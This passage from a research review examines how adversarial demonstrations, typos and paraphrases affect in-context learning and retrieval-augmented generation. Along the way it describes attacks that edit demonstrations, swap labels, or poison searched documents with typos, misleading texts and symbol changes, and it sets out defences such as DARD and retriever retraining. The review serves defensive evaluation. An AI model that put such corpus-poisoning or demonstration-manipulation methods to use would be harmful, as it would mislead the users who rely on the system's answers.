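An ordinary AdvICL attack is tailored to one test input, which the attacker has to know. Wang and colleagues therefore made a second version, which searches for edits that work on 15 inputs at once. With eight demonstrations, it succeeded on 72.3% of unseen DBpedia articles, compared with 33.0% for the ordinary version. Its success rate on RTE was only 9.7%.

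Yu and colleagues ran AdvICL, allowing it to change at most 15% of the text, and added two attacks of their own. Swap-Labels finds the demonstration labels that influence the answer most and replaces them with wrong ones. Swap-Labels (Fix) does the same but keeps the number of demonstrations with each label unchanged. The table gives mean ASRs over the six datasets, calculated from their detailed results.

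| Attack | Random | BM25 | SBERT | Instructor | kNN-ICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvICL | 24.1% | 26.7% | 31.5% | 31.3% | 77.9% |
| Swap-Labels | 88.8% | 90.6% | 91.2% | 88.9% | 67.3% |
| Swap-Labels (Fix) | 59.8% | 53.0% | 54.5% | 56.4% | 65.0% |

Retrieval clearly increases the damage from AdvICL, makes little difference to Swap-Labels and reduces the damage from the restricted version. Averaged over the three attacks, the change in ASR ranges from a fall of 0.8 points with BM25 to a rise of 1.5 with SBERT. These results are more mixed than Yu and colleagues suggest. They put the rise in ASR at 2% and conclude that retrieval makes a model overconfident in its demonstrations.

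The most striking weakness is kNN-ICL's under AdvICL, possibly because the stored probabilities come from prompts with clean demonstrations. Altering the demonstrations in the test prompt shifts the model's output, and that output may no longer match the stored examples of the right label.

The label attacks measure something different from the others, because a demonstration with a swapped label is wrong. A model that follows it is arguably obeying the prompt, and swapped labels also misled the students in the human check. These attacks are so effective because they use a search. *From Compression to Expression* (2025) reports that performance hardly suffered when up to 40% of demonstrations were incorrect, although later errors did more harm than earlier ones.

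When Yu and colleagues replaced half of the demonstrations with unrelated sentences from news articles, accuracy fell only slightly, by an average of 4% of its original value with random selection and 5% to 6% with retrieval.

Two other studies attack demonstrations. In *Fooling GPT with adversarial in-context examples for text classification*, Ranjan, Sun and colleagues lowered performance by slightly editing the examples. In *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning*, He, Xu and colleagues chose edits for their effect on a model's hidden states, and their experiments included GPT-4.

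### Other models of the same period

Yu and colleagues repeated the attacks on LLaMA-2-13B, Mistral-7B, Vicuna-7B and Gemma-7B, using RTE with eight demonstrations. Most of the attacks still worked. Vicuna, a LLaMA model trained on chatbot conversations, was more sensitive to TextBugger and AdvICL, but unrelated demonstrations had almost no effect on it. Gemma was more easily misled by altered demonstrations.

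AdvICL attacks found on one model did not work at all when reused against another, while attacks on the test input transferred better. Swapped labels did less harm to models trained to follow instructions, perhaps because these models depend less on their demonstrations.

Yu and colleagues suggest that Mixtral gained nothing from its size because altered words may send the text to parts of the network that are less suited to the task, but they didn't test this. To save memory, they also ran Mixtral and LLaMA-2-70B in 8-bit form, while they ran the smaller models at full precision, so size wasn't the only difference between the large and small models.

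### DARD

The usual defence against such attacks is adversarial training, which fine-tunes the model on attacked examples with their correct labels. Yu and colleagues propose a cheaper defence, DARD, that leaves the weights alone and puts the attacked examples where the retriever can find them:

1. For each test input, retrieve the eight most similar training examples.
2. Attack those examples with TextBugger, TextFooler and BERT-Attack, and keep the altered versions that fool the model.
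3. Add them to the retrieval pool with their correct labels.
4. Answer test inputs as before, but allow only one version of each training example in a prompt.

The last rule matters because the retriever otherwise filled the prompt with variants of the same example, which lowered both accuracy and robustness.

The table shows the mean ASR on RTE, the only dataset they used for this experiment.

| Retriever | Without DARD | With DARD | Reduction in points |
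|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 74.1% | 63.0% | 11.1 |
| SBERT | 88.2% | 58.5% | 29.7 |
| Instructor | 82.5% | 71.7% | 10.8 |

The paper's headline figure, a reduction of 15%, comes from comparing SBERT with DARD (58.53%) to BM25 without it (74.08%), so it combines the effect of the defence with that of changing the retriever. The comparison is useful for seeing how far the best available result has improved, but it overstates the effect of DARD itself for BM25 and Instructor and greatly understates it for SBERT.

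Yu and colleagues also report that DARD's ASR is 2 points lower than that of adversarial training. However, the fine-tuned model had higher clean accuracy, so it had more correct answers that an attack could change. Average accuracy under attack was practically equal, at 30.7% for DARD with SBERT and 30.5% for adversarial training. DARD's real advantage is that it requires no training.

Adding examples with random edits to the pool helped much less. Random insertions raised the ASR with BM25 from 74.1% to 75.7%, and random deletions lowered it to 71.5%. The benefit seems to depend on including examples altered by the attacks.

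Yu and colleagues built the pool with the same three attacks that they used to test it, so the results don't show whether the altered examples would help against an unfamiliar attack. The examples might teach the model to tolerate odd wording in general, or they might help only against the patterns these attacks produce. A simple check would be to build the pool with two of the attacks and test it with the third, then with an attack unlike any of them, such as realistic typing errors.

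The defender in this experiment also knew the test inputs, because step 1 uses them to choose which training examples to attack. In a real system, the defender would have to attack the whole pool of training examples in advance or guess which ones they would need.

The paper's numbers for RTE are inconsistent. Its description of DARD mentions 872 RTE test inputs and 7,293 distinct training examples, but its list of datasets gives 277 and 2,489. The 872 figure matches the SST-2 test set. The size of the pool behind these results is therefore uncertain.

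### Altered examples in the prompt

Researchers were showing models altered examples before DARD. In *Noisy Exemplars Make Large Language Models More Robust*, Zheng and Saparov (2023) gave GPT-3.5-Turbo and two LLaMA-2 models reasoning problems with random changes. In the synonym test, they replaced each noun or verb with 20% probability, using WordNet synonyms and producing sentences such as "She eats three repasts per day". In the typo test, they swapped neighbouring letters in about 10% of words.

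With one unaltered worked example in the prompt, replacing words with synonyms lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy on GSM8K by 9.7 to 12.2 percentage points, depending on the prompt style, and adding typos lowered it by 3.4 to 4.4. Zheng and Saparov then used eight worked examples and altered from zero to eight of them in the same way as the test problem. For GPT-3.5-Turbo on GSM8K, altering all eight raised accuracy by an average of 3.5 points across synonyms and two other kinds of change, repeated sentences and added intermediate results. Altering the examples didn't help with typos.

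They speculate that typos are common in training data, so the model has already learned to cope with them and gains little from seeing more. If so, the context would help most where the model's parametric knowledge is weakest, which is close to what Yu and colleagues propose. But the examples may also have worked by showing what kind of wording to expect, and a typo in one problem is little help in predicting which word will be misspelled in the next.

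Altered examples can lower a model's accuracy even when the test input is clean, as Qiu and colleagues showed in May 2026. They changed the sentiment of film-review demonstrations with edits such as turning "can say" into "can't say", and updated the labels to match. With 32 of these demonstrations, accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 96.4% to 56.9% for Llama-2-7B and from 98.2% to 66.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. Replacing the demonstrations with neutral statements such as "The sun rises in the east" lowered accuracy much less.

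These edits reversed the sentiment, so they were more drastic than synonyms or typos. Still, their effect suggests that a defence like DARD could lower accuracy on clean inputs. On RTE, DARD raised clean accuracy by 2 to 3 points with BM25 and SBERT but lowered it by 2 points with Instructor.

The altered film reviews hardly affected the largest Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models in the same study. The results of Yu and colleagues come from models released in 2023 and early 2024, so they may not hold for newer ones. The closest studies from 2025 and 2026 cover related questions but don't repeat the comparison of random and retrieved demonstrations under attack. One of them, *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning* (2025), found that models handled inputs unlike the training data better when the demonstrations included written explanations than when they were retrieved.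 Using explanations also takes far fewer labelled examples than retrieval, which works well only with a large pool.

Current models may benefit less from demonstrations of any kind. On the hardest logic problems in Qiu and colleagues' tests, Gemma-4-31B scored 87.3% with no demonstrations and 85.9% with eight clean ones, while Qwen3.5-27B improved from 82.0% to 87.1%. Anyone repeating the experiment on a new model should include a condition with no demonstrations, because retrieved examples could outperform random ones only because the random ones lowered the score.

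## Repeating the test with retrieved passages

A retrieved passage, unlike a labelled example, can contain the fact that a model fails to recall. If the misspelling "Covaleski" causes errors by blocking recall of Stan Coveleski's occupation, a passage that gives his occupation should prevent those errors, because the model can read the answer instead. Passages therefore test Yu and colleagues' suggestion more directly than the retrieved demonstrations they used.

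Retrieved passages can supply facts that a model lacks. Tang, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, had a model write 600 questions about 2025 news articles published after the tested models' training data ended. Qwen2.5-7B answered 15.8% of the questions correctly on its own and 69.8% with the correct passages in its prompt.

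In ordinary use, though, a retriever has to find the correct passage using only the altered question. BM25 relies on shared words, so "Covaleski" doesn't match "Coveleski", and the words that still match, such as "Stan" and "occupation", fit many other people. Retrievers that compare lists of numbers representing the text can handle typos better, but they also split text into tokens, so a typo can change those numbers. The same typo may disrupt both the retrieval and the model's later processing of the question.

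### Search errors and answering errors

Three quantities determine how well a model does with retrieval. Let r be the share of questions for which the retriever finds the right passage, a the model's accuracy on those questions, and b its accuracy on the rest, where it sees only unhelpful passages. Then

accuracy with retrieval = r × a + (1 − r) × b

The table gives invented numbers for two sets of questions. Each cell shows the result for clean questions, then for the same questions with typos.

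| | Obscure topics | Well-known topics |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without passages | 50% → 42% | 75% → 70% |
| Right passage found (r) | 80% → 55% | 80% → 55% |
| Accuracy with the right passage (a) | 90% → 86% | 90% → 86% |
| Accuracy with unhelpful passages (b) | 30% → 26% | 40% → 36% |
| Accuracy with retrieval | 78% → 59% | 80% → 64% |

On obscure topics, typos lower the model's accuracy by 19 points with retrieval and only 8 without it. Retrieval is still well worth using, since it raises accuracy from 42% to 59%. On well-known topics, retrieval raises accuracy from 75% to 80% when the questions are clean but lowers it from 70% to 64% when they contain typos. The model could answer many of these questions without retrieval, but the unhelpful passages led it to wrong answers.

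Retrieval helps overall only if r is greater than (c − b) / (a − b), where c is the accuracy without passages. For the questions with typos, the retriever has to find the right passage more than 27% of the time on obscure topics and more than 68% of the time on well-known ones, because the model already answers more of the well-known ones correctly without passages.

According to the formula, accuracy on obscure topics would fall from 78% to 63% if typos affected only the search. Search errors therefore account for 15 of the 19 lost points, and answering errors account for the other 4.

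### Typos at two rates

Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, measured search and answering separately. They replaced letters in 10% or 25% of a question's words with letters from neighbouring keys, leaving common function words unchanged. One altered question reads "when does the cannes film festival takr place". They made five altered versions of each question and tested four retrievers and three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

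The next table shows results for BM25 and BGE, a retriever that compares texts by representing them as lists of numbers. Recall@5 measures how often the top five search results include the passages the question needs. Natural Questions contains real Google searches, HotpotQA contains questions that require more than one passage, and BioASQ contains biomedical questions.

| Questions | Retriever | Recall@5, clean | Typos in 10% of words | Typos in 25% of words | Share lost at 25% |
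|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | BGE | 64.6% | 50.0% | 34.4% | 47% |
| Natural Questions | BM25 | 35.9% | 25.9% | 17.1% | 52% |
| HotpotQA | BGE | 71.8% | 62.9% | 47.8% | 34% |
| HotpotQA | BM25 | 60.8% | 54.3% | 41.9% | 31% |
| BioASQ | BGE | 36.1% | 30.4% | 27.8% | 23% |
| BioASQ | BM25 | 45.2% | 35.9% | 29.9% | 34% |

A Natural Questions query has about nine words, so one or two typos are enough to do this much damage. Perçin and colleagues conclude that retrievers that match words, such as BM25, withstand typos better. That holds for HotpotQA. On Natural Questions, BM25 loses fewer points than BGE but a larger share of its score, and on BioASQ it loses more by both measures.

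They also had GPT-4o reword the questions more formally, for example as "When is the Cannes Film Festival set to be held?" Of their five alterations, this is the closest to synonym substitution. It lowered BGE's score by only 3% to 5% and BM25's by 9% to 16%. The larger drop for BM25 is expected, because it looks for passages that contain the same words as the question.

Perçin and colleagues measured answering separately by giving the models either no passages or only the correct ones. Typos lowered accuracy a great deal without passages, but the models mostly recovered with the correct ones, especially at the 10% rate. This pattern would be expected if Yu and colleagues' suggestion is right, and the comparison closely resembles the closed-book and open-book design described earlier. But the result doesn't confirm the suggestion, because a correct passage also supplies the correct spelling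 and, with no similar passages beside it, may give away the answer.

In the complete system, the search mattered most. For Llama-3.1-8B with BGE on Natural Questions, at the 25% rate, changes in the final answers correlated at 0.40 with changes in retrieval, but at only 0.03 with changes in the model's answers when it had the correct passages. On BioASQ, the two correlations were 0.23 and 0.12.

### Is a model with retrieval more fragile?

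Retrieval seems to make models more sensitive to how a question is worded. In *Out of Style*, Cao, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) tested two retrievers and nine open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They rewrote questions from four datasets to be less formal, harder to read or more polite. They also added grammatical errors by inserting typos or machine-translating the question into Afrikaans and back. On PopQA, the rewrites lowered accuracy by an average of 22.5% of its original value with retrieval and 10.8% without it.

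A model with retrieval can lose a larger share of its accuracy and still be more accurate than one without. With one of the retrievers, the models' average accuracy on the original PopQA questions was about 55%, and losing 22.5% of that would leave about 43%. A model without retrieval that lost 10.8% of its accuracy would have to start at about 48% to end up at the same level. Small models may well start lower, because PopQA includes many little-known subjects.

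The two losses highlighted in the paper's abstract provide little evidence about the effect of typos. One is a 40.41% relative drop in Recall@5 for a retriever called Contriever on informal rewrites of Bing searches. Recall started at only about 25%, so the drop was about 10 points, and the other retriever lost 15.55% on similar rewrites. The informal questions were also much longer than the originals. One reads, "Hey, do you happen to know who wrote Dolores Claiborne? I'm kinda curious!"

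The other is a 38.86% relative drop in answer match (the share of responses that contain the right answer) on questions with grammatical errors, a group that covers both typos and translation. Translation was more harmful than typos. With the better retriever, it lowered answer match by 22% to 34% on average, depending on the dataset, compared with 8% to 21% for typos. But translation can damage a name, as in one published example where the ship HMS Blankney became "HMS Blankey". Human checks of 100 questions found that 97% of rewrites kept their meaning, though it is debatable whether a question about "HMS Blankey" does.

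Each prompt also included a worked example in both its original and rewritten forms, which may have made the models more robust to the rewrites.

Typos often pushed the right passage down the list of results without removing it. With Contriever, they lowered recall by 22% when the system kept five passages and by 12% when it kept 100. A second program that reorders the results can therefore recover some of the lost passages. In a test on PopQA, reordering raised answer accuracy by 8.5% on rewritten questions and 1.8% on the originals.

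Cao, Bhandari and colleagues and Perçin and colleagues appear to disagree about whether passages protect a model, but they compared different things. A model copes well with typos when the correct passage is in its prompt, but it may never see that passage if it depends on a search to find it.

### Correcting the question or retraining the retriever

In *QE-RAG*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested two ways to repair the search. They added errors to questions from six datasets: common misspellings, letters from neighbouring keys, and the kind of look-alike letters that handwriting recognition produces. One version of the benchmark has errors in 20% of the questions, and another has errors in 40%.

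The first experiment combined correct and corrupted questions with the passages retrieved using each. The model answered better when it received either the correct question or the passages retrieved with it, and best when it received both. This suggests that the errors interfere with both search and answering.

Zhang and colleagues then tried the following methods with two models, Llama3-8B and Qwen2-7B. The scores are average F1, or word overlap.

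| Method | No corrupted questions | 20% corrupted | 40% corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 41.8 | 38.0 | 34.4 |
| Model corrects the question, then retrieval | 27.9 | 26.9 | 31.8 |
| Retriever trained on corrupted questions | 42.3 | 39.1 | 35.1 |
| Retrained retriever and trained correction | 42.3 | 40.2 | 37.5 |

The fall from 41.8 to 34.4 looks mild because most of the questions were still clean. If the clean questions kept their average of 41.8, the corrupted ones must have scored about 23:

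(34.4 − 0.6 × 41.8) / 0.4 ≈ 23

The version with 20% corrupted questions gives almost the same estimate, so corrupting a question cut its score by nearly half. However, the errors were heavy, because the program selected each word with a 30% probability, or about three words in a typical nine-word question.

Simply asking the model to correct the question lowered the score from 41.8 to 27.9 even when the question had no errors. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to overcorrection, in which a model replaces unusual wording with something more common. Rare names are an obvious risk, because a model that hasn't learned the name Coveleski can't identify the correct spelling. These were small models from 2024, and current ones would probably correct questions more reliably.

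The 31.8 in the table is probably a mistake, since it would mean the method worked better with more errors. In the 40% results for Qwen2, several methods' scores seem to be one row out of place. Moving them back gives 26.7 for direct correction and 35.9 for the retrained retriever.

The retrained retriever learned from corrupted questions, each paired with the passage needed to answer its correct version. Training moved each question's list of numbers closer to that of its passage and further from those of other passages. The last method retrieves passages with the corrupted question, and a model fine-tuned for the task then uses them to correct the question. The passages can show how to spell a name, which the model may not know without them. By the same estimate as before, the combined method raised the score on corrupted questions from about 23 to about 30, well short of 42. It did not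 lower the score on clean questions.

### Altering questions and passages together

*RARE* (Zeng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) altered both the questions and the passages. Its 6,000 test questions came from company filings, economic surveys and US housing reports, most of them recent enough that models were unlikely to have memorised the answers. Changes to the questions included typos, synonyms, altered grammar and irrelevant additions. The study tested three kinds of passage: ones automatically translated into another language and back, ones with the answer deleted, and ones returned by a real search.

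A model counts as robust on a question if it behaves as follows:

- If it can answer without passages, it still answers correctly whatever passages it receives.
- If it can't, it answers correctly when a passage contains the answer and otherwise says that the answer isn't available.

The nine models scored between 0.55 and 0.65 when the question was altered and the correct passage was left unchanged, and between 0.36 and 0.51 when the passages were altered instead. Altered passages were the weakest point for seven of the nine models, though Zeng and colleagues conclude that this holds for all of them. The two exceptions, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini, did worse with real search results (0.34 and 0.35) than on the combined passage score (0.47 and 0.40).

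The two scores also measure different abilities. To do well on altered passages, a model has to indicate when the answer is missing, whereas the correct passage always contains it. The model may also have failed on some of the original questions, so a score of 0.6 on altered questions doesn't mean the changes caused a 40% loss. And because the score combines synonyms with the other changes, it doesn't show how much harm synonyms alone do when the correct passage is present.

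### Typos inside the passages

An attacker with no access to the user's question can still alter the documents that a system searches, for instance by editing a public web page. *Typos that Broke the RAG's Back* (2024) introduced an attack that adds typos to these documents using a genetic algorithm, which makes many altered versions of a text, keeps the most harmful, and combines and alters them again. A typo can lower a passage's rank in the search results or garble the fact that the model needs.

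Much of the later work on altered documents moved away from typos. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025), which focuses on health questions, describes several attacks that insert whole documents written to mislead. These attacks pose a different problem from typos, because a model that repeats a false document has read it correctly. The paper also notes that some attacks need access to users' searches or the retriever's inner workings, which a real attacker may not have.

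*EmoRAG* (2025) is closer to the typo attacks because it takes over the search with minor changes to symbols instead of misleading content. It manipulated RAG systems more successfully than the attacks it was compared with, including planted documents. The systems easily retrieved the planted documents, but the models often failed to give the answer the attacker wanted. How well an attack misleads the search therefore doesn't reliably predict how many answers will change.

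### When the model decides whether to search

Some systems retrieve passages only when the model seems to need them, which saves time and avoids adding irrelevant passages that could worsen its answer. These systems must estimate whether the model's parametric knowledge is sufficient, and an altered question can make that estimate wrong.

Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026), in *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, had 12 people write two new versions of each of 600 questions without changing the meaning. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the decision about whether to search changed for up to 55% of questions, depending on the dataset. A question counted if at least one of its new versions changed the decision. Some decisions might have changed even without rewording, so anyone repeating the experiment should also ask each original question twice.

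A changed decision doesn't always lead to a wrong answer, but accuracy fell too. On a set of questions that require several facts, spelling errors lowered the accuracy of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, from 63.4% to 50.6%. The errors were severe, as in "Who is ght childer ar the directer of filme Mukhyamantri". The system skipped a search it needed in up to 9.4% of cases with spelling errors, which can account for only part of the 12.8-point drop.

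Later searches can also go wrong when a system searches repeatedly, because an early misunderstanding has more chances to grow. Jang and colleagues describe a question comparing the directors of two films, one of them *Harvest: 3,000 Years*. A person reworded the question and introduced a typo, "Yearst". The model's first two searches were nearly the same as for the original question and found the right documents. The third and fourth failed. The third left out the director's birth year, and the fourth looked for a "korean movie director", although the question didn't mention Korea.

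### When parametric knowledge protects the model

Reliance on stored knowledge, the suspected weakness so far, can help a model when the retrieved passages meant to remedy that weakness are irrelevant or misleading. For example, a model that already knows Coveleski's occupation can ignore a passage about an actor with a similar name.

Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence that models cope well with ordinary search results, in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*. They gave 11 models 1,500 questions with 5 to 100 Wikipedia passages, in three orders. They scored how often the models did at least as well with passages as without, how often extra passages did no harm, and how little the order mattered. All 11 scored above 80% on all three measures, and GPT-4o and o3-mini scored above 90%.

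This is evidence against the idea that imperfect searches routinely mislead models. But the questions were unaltered, so the results don't measure the effect of typos. The first measure also understates the harm, because it counts a question as unharmed if the model gets it wrong both with and without passages. If a model can answer 60% of questions on its own, a score of 90% could mean that adding passages makes it get one in six of those questions wrong.

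Mistral Large did worse with passages than without. On about 14% of the questions, it answered correctly without passages but incorrectly with them. Its accuracy would have been about 12 points higher if passages had never turned a right answer into a wrong one. Larger models were often less robust on this measure, probably because they answered more questions correctly without passages and so had more right answers to lose.

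To make better use of stored knowledge, Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues had each model draft an answer without passages, then showed it the draft along with the passages. This consistently made the models more robust, but it could also limit their best accuracy, presumably because they kept some wrong drafts. The benefit may not come entirely from the stored facts, since revising a draft can help for other reasons. The method could also backfire when a question is misspelled, because a draft saying that Stan Covaleski was an actor, for example, might keep the model from relying on the passage.

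Tang and colleagues studied a different protection, which writes the retrieved passages into the model's weights. For each passage, they trained a small set of additional weights on a rewritten copy and three question-answer pairs. They report that this makes a model more robust to irrelevant passages than putting the text in the prompt does. Their results on ComplexWebQuestions, a set of multi-step questions, fit that conclusion. Qwen2.5-7B scored 33.7% alone, 26.0% with three retrieved passages in its prompt and 44.7% with the same passages in its weights.

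But the added weights stored few details. On the 2025 news questions, they raised accuracy only from 15.8% to 20.3%, while the model reached 69.8% by reading the passages. Some of the gain on ComplexWebQuestions may therefore come from practice at answering questions. The knowledge in these weights also came from retrieved passages, so it is weak evidence about what a model learned in its original training.

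### Unchanged accuracy can hide changed answers

Irrelevant text can change many of a model's answers without changing its average accuracy. This is the main point of *The Illusion of Robustness: Aggregate Accuracy Hides Prediction Flips under Task-Irrelevant Context* (2026). Its grading instructions count only the final answer in each response, so a response that switches answers partway through and then returns to the first one doesn't count as a flip.

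If an irrelevant passage turns 60 of 1,000 answers from right to wrong and another 60 from wrong to right, the flip rate is 12% but accuracy stays the same. The 60 gains don't help a user who depends on one of the 60 lost answers. In the 11-model study, adding passages also improved some answers and spoiled others, even where average accuracy rose.

These flips also bear on the claim that context makes predictions less noisy. Retrieval may make a model's answers more stable when the passage is correct and less stable when it is irrelevant. To measure this effect, the tester has to compare answers question by question.

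### What to hold fixed

A fair comparison of a model with and without retrieval uses the same questions throughout. If the tester drops questions for which the search failed, retrieval will look safer than it is. The tester should run both the original and the altered version of every question under these conditions:

| Condition | What the model sees | Main causes of a loss when the question is altered |
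|---|---|---|
| No passages | The question alone | Misreading or missed recall |
| Correct passage supplied | The question, the correct passage and some similar ones | Misreading |
| Passages from the original question's search | The question and a realistic set of results | Misreading, or less resistance to unhelpful passages |
| Passages from the altered question's search | The question and whatever that search finds | All of these except missed recall where a passage has the answer, plus search errors |

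For the original question, the last two conditions are identical. For the altered question, the difference between them shows how much the worse search hurts performance. The condition that always supplies the correct passage shows whether the model can still use the answer when the search can't fail. As in the earlier design, the similar passages force the model to use the question.

The alterations must also be the same in both tests. The tester can create random typos once and reuse them, but an attack that searches for harmful edits will find different ones for a model with retrieval, some of which work by misleading the retriever. The tester should first reuse the edits found without passages, to keep the comparison fair, and then run a new search against the whole system to estimate its worst-case performance.
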